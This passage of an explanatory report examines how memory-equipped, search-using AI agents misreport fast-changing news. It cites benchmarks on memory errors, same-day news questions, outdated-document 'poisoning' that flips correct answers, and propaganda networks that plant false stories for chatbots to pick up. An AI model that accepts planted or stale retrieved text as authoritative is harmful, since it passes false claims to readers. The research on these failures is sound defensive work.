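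Ha and colleagues traced errors in a different test of long conversations. When a system answered a question that the conversation couldn't settle, 97.7% of the errors came from what it had stored. When the conversation did contain the answer but the system got it wrong, 63.8% of the errors came from retrieval. A developer would need to fix both storage and retrieval.

### Keeping hedges and provenance

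The simplest remedy is to save any doubt about a statement along with it. Kwon instructed the model that writes the memories to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a claim was unverified. With this prompt, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted normally on statements that deserved confidence.

Any doubt about a memory has to be expressed in the memory's own wording. When Kwon left Mem0's confident sentence unchanged and added an "unverified" label beside it, the five models still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests, down from 72%. Instructing the agent not to trust the memory stopped nearly all wrong decisions, but made it refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. For the bridge agent, "A rescue worker estimated at noon that about seven people had died" is safer than "Seven people died (unverified)".

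Provenance adds the means to check. *Agent Zero Memory* attaches three things to every stored item *x*:

$$\pi(x) = \langle o(x), t(x), \text{ev}(x) \rangle$$

Here *o(x)* is the kind of origin, such as a conversation or a document, *t(x)* is the time when the system created the item, and *ev(x)* is a pointer to the original evidence. The system also has a rule called a citation lock. The set of items the agent cites, *C*, must be a subset of the set it opened, *O*, and some item in *C* must support each claim. Otherwise the agent must abstain.

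The company behind the system says this design makes fabrication structurally impossible. Software can easily enforce the first condition by rejecting links to unopened items. But a model can misjudge whether an item supports a claim, as the citation studies described earlier found. An opened item can also be an old memory, so to report a death toll, the agent has to follow the pointer back to the original report and then search for a newer one.

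The creation time also needs care, because it can be later than the time the information was given. If the agent saves a noon interview at 15:00, *t(x)* is 15:00, even though the rescue worker gave the number at noon. A news agent should store both times, and some systems also store the dates between which a fact holds. Kwon's result with the false "system of record" is another reason to follow the pointer, because a model may accept a label without checking what is behind it.

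Another remedy is to reject a fact if its source doesn't support it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask a model five times how well the source supports a new entry, on a scale from 0 to 1, and save the entry if the average is at least 0.7:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k \ge 0.7$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the score on attempt *k*. Zhang and Li tested the method on real conversations to which they had added true statements and an equal number of false copies, each with one detail changed. The filter reduced the share of saved entries that were false from 50% to 34.1% on one set and 36.7% on another. On the first set, it kept 15 of 50 false statements but only 29 of 50 true ones. On the second, it kept 22 of 41 false statements and 38 of 41 true ones.

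That is a modest improvement, especially since the store already held the true version of each fact for comparison. Like the citation measures described earlier, the filter would accept "Seven people died" if the noon article gave that number.

### Separating kinds of memory

A developer can also keep different kinds of memory separate. Ha and colleagues give the example of a user with asthma who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The memory store contains a medical warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, a record that a friend took it and felt better, and a rule to recommend common painkillers. All three are about headaches or ibuprofen, so a system that ranks by similarity may put the warning last, even though it should override the others.

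Their system, MemGuard, keeps general facts, events and procedures in three separate stores and compares each new entry only with others of its kind. An account of one friend's headache therefore can't overwrite the medical warning. Links between stores record how entries relate. When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each kind of memory will be and divides the search accordingly:

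$$k_\tau = \lfloor w_\tau K \rfloor$$

Here *K* is the total number of entries to retrieve, *w<sub>τ</sub>* is the weight for type *τ*, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the bridge agent can retrieve 20 entries and asks what to check before posting a toll. With weights of 0.6 for procedures, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for facts, it would retrieve 12 procedures, 6 events and 2 facts. The system then follows the links to find related entries of other types.

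On a test of personal memories, replacing a single shared store with separate stores alone lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Dividing the search by type raised it to 74.2%, and following the links raised it to 79.4%. The full design thus scored about 3 points higher than the shared store.

On HaluMem, MemGuard recorded 70.8% of changes correctly, against 62.1% for MemOS, but answered fewer questions correctly (59.5% against 67.2%). Part of its lead in storing facts may come from the choice of model. With GPT-4.1-mini, 89.5% of its stored memories were accurate, compared with 74.5% when Ha and colleagues switched to GPT-4o on a fifth of the data. The best earlier system, which also used GPT-4o, scored 61.9%. MemGuard's better organisation also makes saving slower, at 17.8 seconds for ten entries against about 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

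MemGuard's types don't determine which entries can serve as evidence. MemGuard could file "Seven people died" as a fact or an event, and an agent could cite it either way. The bridge agent needs software that accepts citations only to pages opened during the current task. EvoNote has such a rule for its links. Enforcing the rule in software is more dependable than prompting the model not to treat memories as facts.

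### Requiring a second source

Checking an important memory against a source outside the store is the remedy with the clearest results. Kwon gave the access agent a directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory still described her as an admin. Three models decided all 30 requests correctly without referring any to a person. They used the directory even when the memory was worded confidently and the prompt didn't warn them about it.

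The directory was always right and the agent knew it was authoritative, so the test shows only the value of a reliable second source. Hedges and provenance still help the agent decide when a check is worth the effort, but they protect less against someone who writes a confident lie into the memory.

For the bridge agent, the official statement at 18:40 serves the same purpose as the directory. At 13:15 no such statement exists, and the agent may find only a second article with the same toll of 7. If both articles quote the same rescue worker, the agent still has only one source. It could then attribute the number to that person and give the time, or wait.

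## Finding the right report on the day's news

An official statement can correct a bad memory, but the agent first has to find it among dozens of articles about the same bridge, all published within hours. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well chatbots do this. They asked six models about stories the BBC had just published in six languages, then sorted the wrong answers by cause.

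### Two weeks of same-day questions

The test ran from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, a program collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the Hindi articles were not translations of the English ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service about details in the articles, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. That made 150 questions a day and 2,100 in all.

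Each question began with the day's date and had five options. The wrong options imitated common mistakes, such as a number close to the right one or a figure for part of a group instead of the whole. All six models answered each day's questions in parallel, each using its own company's web search.

| Model | All six services | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
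| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in every 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in every 7. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search got about 60% right in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. The improvement is large, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

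Gemini 3 Flash came first, but it had also written the questions and may have phrased them in ways that suited it. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that this added at most about 1 point to its score relative to the other top models. It led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that it is the better of the two.

The BBC is also a favourable choice of publisher, because search engines index it well and other outlets often carry the same facts. A local newspaper may be the first to report a bridge collapse, but its articles would probably be harder to find.

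### How much the answer options helped

People who ask about the news don't supply five possible answers, so on April 6, 2026, the team asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Three models graded the free answers, accepting paraphrases and close rounding, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which the team could score in only four of the languages, to 22 points for GPT-4o mini. The models' ranking stayed the same.

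Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from the five options for the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{5}$$

An accuracy of 86.9% gives *k* = 83.6%, so blind guessing would add only about 3 points. The options must have helped in other ways. A model can rule out options that contradict what it has read, and it can search for the exact figures they contain.

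Some of the drop may also be harmless. The graders marked "I could not find this" as wrong, and the published scores combine such answers with false ones. The difference matters for the bridge agent, which can choose not to post if it can't find a death toll.

Open-ended answers also did poorly in a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of chatbot answers about current affairs had at least one significant problem.

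### Answering without a search

The team also repeated the English questions from all 14 days with web search switched off. The models' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. GPT-5 dropped the least, by 31 points. Grok 4 dropped the most, by 46 points, going from less than one error per day's 25 questions to about 12.

The models got half the questions right without reading the news, partly because random guessing would get 20% right and many questions were about new developments in stories already in their training data. By the same formula, the models could recall or infer the answers to an estimated 39% to 51% of the questions. This share tends to rise as questions age and newer models learn the answers in training, which is one reason *LiveNewsBench* (2026), another test of news search, regularly replaces its questions.

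Chatbots that can search the web don't always do it. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told Wired journalists that the capture hadn't happened. Two days later, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI probably didn't retrain the model in two days, so the fault was more likely in how the product decided whether to search.

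Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when models choose to search, using 200 questions from news articles published in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the 191 questions with valid results, although it got 38 of those 39 right. It declined to answer 90 others that it could have looked up. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mistral Small received an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts and GPT-5 mini did not.

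The wording of a question also affected how well models did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1, giving credit for searching and answering correctly and deducting points for failing to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and about 0.57 on questions without one. Every question in the BBC test began with the date, so the models in that test may have searched more reliably than they would for a casual question. The developer of the bridge agent can avoid this problem by requiring a search before every post, as EvoNote does.

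### Eight kinds of error

The six models gave 1,497 wrong answers over the two weeks. Three judging models sorted these into eight types, illustrated here with the bridge:

| Type of error | Share of errors | What the bridge agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | Find no article that gives a death toll, and guess |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | Find an article about the storm that brought the bridge down, and report the storm's 11 deaths across the region as the bridge toll |
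| Answer formatting | 9.2% | Work out that the toll is 6 but enter 7 in the answer field |
| Inference override | 8.2% | Read the official figure of 6 but write 7, reasoning that a death toll can't fall |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | Credit the police with an estimate that a rescue worker gave |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | Open the right statement but mistake the number of injured for the number of dead |
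| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | Give the noon count as the evening count |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | Turn "at least 4" into "4" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence together caused 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would help more than better reasoning. They add that bad searches are partly due to the model, since it writes the queries and chooses which results to use. The shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three on another 36.1%. A fixed order of priority settled the rest.

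Retrieval failures were most common for local details. One question was about when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the BBC, he heard nothing until after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro apparently never found his account. It answered 15:30 after reading that the shooting began at 13:20 and the lockdown lasted more than two hours. The reasoning was sensible, but no source gave that time. An agent that similarly estimated a death toll from the number of cars on a bridge would be fabricating a claim.

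The formatting errors matter less for an agent that writes sentences. In one such error, GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, then submitted the answer letter for a different ministry.

Inference override made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other model's. Sometimes a model replaced the article's figure with a standard one. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, but the test counted the usual official figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles) as wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model found a particular report, but such an answer would not mislead a reader.

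### A faithful answer from the wrong source

One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language shipping sources commonly give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 used one of those sources and answered 10%.

This answer would pass the grounding checks described earlier, because GPT-5 named its source and the source supports the figure. The answer was wrong only because the question came from a different report. Both figures may be correct, since they describe different groups of mariners at different times. The question didn't specify which count to use, so a model could hardly have answered 7% without finding that report or another with the same figure.

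Suzgun and colleagues call this a failure of "evidence binding", which means connecting an answer to the particular statement the question is about. They found three common forms. A model may use an English source in place of a local one, as GPT-5 did here. It may use a figure with a different scope, such as a country's crude oil imports instead of its total imports. Or it may give the usual facts about a subject when the question asks what a particular person said.

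Two of the published errors closely resemble the bridge example. BBC Arabic reported that floods had forced about 180,000 people to leave the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which may have come from an earlier stage of the evacuation. Since 50,000 was not among the options, it chose 10,000, a figure it had not found anywhere. In the other case, the BBC reported that the Tumbler Ridge shooting had killed nine people, six of them children. GPT-5 cited a magazine and answered that five were children.

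Errors like these suggest that outdated figures cause more trouble than the 1.8% share for temporal misalignment implies. Suzgun and colleagues also think this share is too low, because the judges often classified confusion about dates as source divergence.

The BBC's figure was not always better. The BBC reported an audience of 125 million for Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro's answer was 135 million, which several other outlets had reported, with a note that about 125 million was the average audience for the game itself. The answer was marked wrong, although the BBC may have confused the two audiences.

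To avoid source divergence, the bridge agent could record four things with every death toll it finds: what the figure counts, the place it covers, the time of the count, and who gave it. Two tolls conflict only if the first three match. A toll of 11 across the region and one of 6 at the bridge can both be right, as can 7 "dead or missing" at noon and 6 "dead" in the evening. Knowing who gave each figure helps the agent decide between tolls that do conflict.

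### Lower accuracy in Hindi

The models averaged 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Every model did worst in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues don't think the models had trouble understanding Hindi, because the models wrote it fluently and reasoned competently in it. They also found no general penalty for languages other than English, since the averages for French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English average.

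Their main explanation is that Hindi questions often led to English pages, which gave different details. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. Across all six services, nine of the ten most cited sites were mainly in English.

This probably explains only part of the gap. English Wikipedia accounted for just 3.1% of the citations in answers to Hindi questions. The models also relied heavily on English sites for Russian questions, citing Wikipedia and the Guardian together more than twice as often as the leading Russian outlet. They still averaged 89.9% in Russian. Poor indexing of Hindi pages may matter more than the use of English sources.

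The choice of stories also contributed to the gap, because BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the models did worse on in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team also sent all its questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English results, so a user in India might get better answers.

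Search also helped less in Hindi. Switching it off lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only 15 points, about half the drop in English, because its accuracy with search was already low.

More recent products still perform differently across languages. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report significant differences between English and Spanish answers to voters' questions. The analysis covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products, but it concerns election information, not same-day news.

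If the bridge were in India, the agent should search in Hindi as well as English. It would still have to judge whether the sources it found were reliable. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reports that DeepSeek answered a Mandarin question about a petition in Taiwan with a false claim from the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

### When publishers block AI companies

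A website can use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which pages they may read. The BBC uses this file to restrict AI companies, and it has threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its articles without permission. A company that respects these restrictions will have more trouble finding BBC articles, however good its search is.

The share of answers that cited the BBC ranged from 28.5% for Grok 4 to zero for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, with Gemini Flash at 6.9%, Gemini Pro at 4.1% and GPT-5 at 0.2%. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. They believe the differences reflect access at least as much as search quality, and that Grok 4's high rate may mean its company collects pages more aggressively.

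Claude 4.5 Sonnet still got 90.4% of the questions right, so most of the facts were available elsewhere. But the test favours models that can read the BBC, because the questions came from its articles. The 4.6-point gap between Grok 4 and Claude may therefore be partly due to the companies' policies on reading publishers' pages.

An agent that can't open a news site may miss its corrections. Suppose a local newspaper corrects its death toll from 7 to 6 but blocks the bridge agent from reading its site. The agent might find the figure of 7 on another site that rewrote the original article and never updated it. It should cite that site rather than the newspaper, so that readers can tell where the number came from.

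### Questions that contain a mistake

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test the effect of such errors, the team had Gemini 3 Flash alter one fact in each of 100 English questions from four days of the study. For example, a BBC article described a group of nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked about the make-up of the group of six survivors. One option described the right sort of group but applied that description to the wrong people.

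These questions had a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", which was correct when the premise was false. The team also checked whether each model pointed out or corrected the false premise when explaining its answer.

| Model | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

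On ordinary questions from the same days, these models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is barely better than the 17% it would get by choosing at random. One question incorrectly described the son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson as having just died at 84 and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave a name without mentioning that it was the father who had died.

Noticing the mistake and choosing the right option were partly separate abilities. Claude noticed 78 mistakes but chose correctly only 46 times, so it noticed the mistake and still chose a wrong answer in at least 32 cases. Grok 4 chose correctly at least 11 times without mentioning any mistake. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's search often found the real facts, which would have ruled out the other options.

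Grok 4 may also have been more willing to choose the sixth option. The ordinary questions didn't include that option, so the test can't show how often a cautious model would reject a valid question. The results come from only four models and 100 English questions, all deliberately altered, so they reveal a weakness but don't measure how often it affects ordinary users. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive for the same reason.

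This test is closer to the bridge agent's work than the ordinary questions are, because the agent always starts from a post that may be false. Suppose someone writes, "Why won't the police name the seven workers who died on the bridge?" An agent that searches for the reason has already accepted that seven people died, that they were workers, and that the police are withholding their names. The agent should check each of these claims first.

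Chatbots did better on a later test with another kind of false premise. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign governments. One of the 30 questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when it was Russia that had shelled it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). A search can easily expose a propaganda story about a famous building because the story is likely to attract news coverage and fact-checks, but there may be no article that corrects a wrong name or number in a user's question. The newer result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that chatbots have overcome the weakness in the BBC test.

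### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since replaced all six models in the BBC test. Nobody appears to have repeated that test with the newer models, but related tests suggest that changing facts remain difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported an audit in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. *LiveSearch* (October 2026) tested six models on financial questions whose answers a program recalculates every day. Using ordinary web search, the models answered between 70.9% and 76.7% of the questions correctly. Over three days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions.

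The most detailed of the later tests appears to contradict the BBC study. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 English questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 got 70.1% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. The main cause of failure was poor use of the evidence after the search, rather than the search itself.

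To find the cause of each error, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search results contained the information needed. They then asked the model again, giving it only the pages with the right evidence. If it succeeded, they added back the other search results, kept any necessary page the search had missed, and asked once more. If the model failed this time, the extra pages must have distracted it.

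Of the failures they reviewed, 88.9% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro involved a problem after the search, while 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively, involved a bad query or missing results. Some failures involved both kinds of problem. The percentages and significance tests imply that the team reviewed 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of problem is too large to be chance.

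The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they distinguish search errors from reasoning errors differently. Suzgun and colleagues treat an answer from the wrong source as a retrieval problem, while Hu and colleagues count it as a reasoning problem if the right information was also in the results. One published error from the BBC test shows the difference. The BBC reported that US tariff revenue had reached $240 billion in a year. Gemini 3 Pro's search found a source with a yearly rate of $240 billion, and the model mentioned it but chose $320 billion from another source.

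The questions also differed, since most in the BBC test were about a single detail from one article, while many of the later ones require facts from several pages. The hardest 64 questions came from a set whose writers kept revising each question until leading models failed it. The lower scores therefore don't mean that newer models are worse at following the news.

GPT-5.4 was probably also more accurate than its score suggests. It was marked wrong on 43 questions, but the team seems to have attributed only 18 of those errors to the system. Most of the faults the team found in the reference answers were due to facts that had changed since the answers were written. Anyone who tests the bridge agent against a saved death toll could likewise mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

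Search quality still matters for the newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. With each of three outside tools, it scored between 36.1% and 43.1%, below the 48.6% it scored without search. Poor results may have led it away from answers it already knew. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model that knew far fewer of the answers, improved with every tool. A developer should therefore test the bridge agent's model and search tool together, on stories in which the death toll has changed.

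## News reports that are outdated, contradictory or planted

A story whose death toll keeps changing can mislead the bridge agent in four ways:

| Problem | At the bridge | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | At 18:50, the search index does not yet contain the official statement from 18:40. | Opening the officials' website directly |
| Outranked report | The index contains the statement, but the morning article that gives 4 ranks above it. | Dated queries, ranking by recency |
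| Unsettled facts | At 13:15, police have confirmed 4 deaths and a rescue worker estimates 7. | Reporting both figures, or waiting |
| Planted report | A website posing as a local newspaper claims that 60 people died and that officials are hiding it. | Checking who runs the site |

The agent should save its search results, because a developer who sees only the wrong number in a post can't tell which problem caused it. The wrong remedy can also do harm. For example, ranking by recency doesn't help when the index lacks the right page, and it moves a newly published planted report up the list.

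### Why the first hours are worst

Soon after a collapse, only a few people have first-hand knowledge, and most web pages repeat what those few have said. If each early report has a 30% chance of being wrong, three independent reports would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but three copies of one report would all be wrong 30% of the time. An agent that counts pages can't distinguish between these cases.

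The pages may also come from the wrong place. When an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, many videos, pictures and posts came from Bangkok, in neighbouring Thailand. Eurovision News' *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes Myanmar as a notoriously difficult place to get information from. A search in the hours afterwards would have returned plenty of material about the earthquake but very little about how many people had died in Myanmar.

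Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. An accident creates a temporary one, because people search for the death toll before the count is finished. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose working paper NPR cites, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

### Twenty-two broadcasters test four assistants

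The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added slant to a broadcaster's reporting.

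| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall figure considerably. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant issue. Major accuracy problems were more evenly spread, affecting 20% of all answers and between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers.

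Outdated information was one of the most common faults. *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (Deutsche Welle, 2025) gives two examples. In one answer, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. In another, it named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, although Mark Rutte had replaced him in October 2024. A search index would almost certainly have included the news about Rutte by then, so ChatGPT probably relied on its training data or on an old page.

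In an answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot named Francis as the current pope even though the same answer gave his date of death as April 21. In an answer to the BBC, it cited a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

The question closest to the bridge example was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had significant issues, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. All four assistants struggled with the death toll, in several languages. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combine articles published at different times, which produces a misleading account of a developing story.

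By then the earthquake was two months old. The early counts were still online and could mislead an assistant long after the story had stopped changing. The broadcasters also had to choose their questions well in advance, so the test included few stories that were still unfolding. Assistants may therefore make more errors on breaking news than they did in the test.

### Why scores from 2026 look so much better

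A few months later, the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of Suzgun and colleagues' same-day news questions. This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to.

The EBU's 45% counts answers with any significant issue, such as a missing link, while a multiple-choice test gives full marks for the right option. On accuracy alone, 80% of the answers in the EBU study had no significant problem. The 2026 chatbots got only about 70% right when they had to answer without options, but the two tests asked different kinds of questions, so this doesn't show that chatbots got worse. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the scoring, which can also change the result within a single study. In the election audit mentioned earlier, the failure rate rises from nearly 36% for factual errors alone to 90% if bias and source selection also count, according to Bloomberg Government.

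The models that the EBU tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also now well out of date. Among answers that the BBC evaluated, the share with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The real improvement may have been larger, because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round and free ones in the later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026.

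The bridge agent's task is more like the EBU's test, because the agent has to write an answer in its own words and support it with a link.

### What one outdated passage does

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) controlled what the model read, which nobody does in a test of live chatbots. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, and wherever an edit had changed a fact, a language model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. The search collection contained both versions of each article.

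Each model's score was the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, with unsure answers counting as neither. On 10,000 questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7% and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29.9%. The models did fairly well when the search found only the current passage. Adding an outdated passage lowered their scores by at least 20%. They did worse when the search found only the outdated passage than when it found nothing useful, because in the latter case they tended to admit that they didn't know.

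These results came even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last edit and an instruction to prefer the latest information, and the search engine favoured newer pages. However, the models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked whether an outdated document can overturn an answer that the model already knows. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. Their measure is

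$$P = \frac{\text{answers right without the document but wrong with it}}{\text{answers right without the document}}$$

GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own. After it read one outdated document per question, 74 of those answers (89%) became wrong. Across four open models and four subjects, this share ranged from 17% to 91%.

The highest rates overstate the danger. In the main test, the prompt called the document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge, so a model that gave the outdated answer was partly doing as it was told. In a smaller comparison, Ahmed and colleagues gave the document a neutral heading and varied only the instruction:

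| Model | Document only | Told to follow the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (51 questions) | 37% | 75% |
| Llama (53 questions) | 30% | 66% |

An outdated document overturned about a third of the correct answers even when the prompt had no instruction to trust retrieved documents. A developer who adds "always trust the retrieved documents" to the bridge agent's prompt to prevent fabrication could make the problem much worse.

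The models could already answer all these questions correctly, but the bridge agent has no correct memory of today's death toll to check the morning article against.

### When the reports disagree

Contradictory search results are common even for unambiguous questions. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites work by Liu and others in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of such questions. It also cites work by Hou and others in which leading models often ignored the conflict and answered too confidently.

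The agent's response should depend on how the reports disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates answers that one person could accept together from answers that can't all be right. A good response combines compatible answers without presenting them as a debate. For example, "Police have confirmed at least 4 deaths" and "a rescue worker estimates about 7" are compatible, and they seem to conflict only if the agent drops the qualifiers. If one report says seven people died and another says six, the agent has to choose between them or tell readers that reports differ.

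A second report helps even when it contradicts the first. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) gave models either a false passage alone or a false passage with a true one. The models did much better with the pair than with the false passage alone. A lone early report is therefore the worst case, because the model has nothing to compare it with.

### Reports published to be found

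Some publishers post false reports so that search engines and chatbots will find them. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers, and suggested that the network was deliberately "grooming" language models.

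A peer-reviewed audit the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Almost all of those links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The audit therefore attributes the links to these data voids and finds little evidence of grooming. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

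The audit used only 13 prompts, so a different selection could have changed its result considerably. The two explanations are also compatible, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap in coverage. Either way, the bridge agent is most exposed when it asks a very specific question about something no reliable source has covered, as it must in the first hour after a collapse.

Later audits found few Pravda links but plenty of other state media. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of them, but only two links came from the Pravda network. The wording of the question made a difference:

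| Question | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% |
| Assumes a pro-Russian view | 18% |
| Demands evidence for a pro-Russian view | 24% |

These figures count all citations, including any in which a chatbot cited a source to reject it. In one case, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by RT, a Russian state outlet. A blocklist containing only RT's own address would have missed the copy. In July 2026, chatbots were still citing propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

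In the NPR and NewsGuard experiment described earlier, six chatbots debunked the planted stories about three quarters of the time. They challenged these stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

In one failure, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. A correction on social media is too short to include a warning that late, so the bridge agent would have to open the magazine's own site before naming it as a source.

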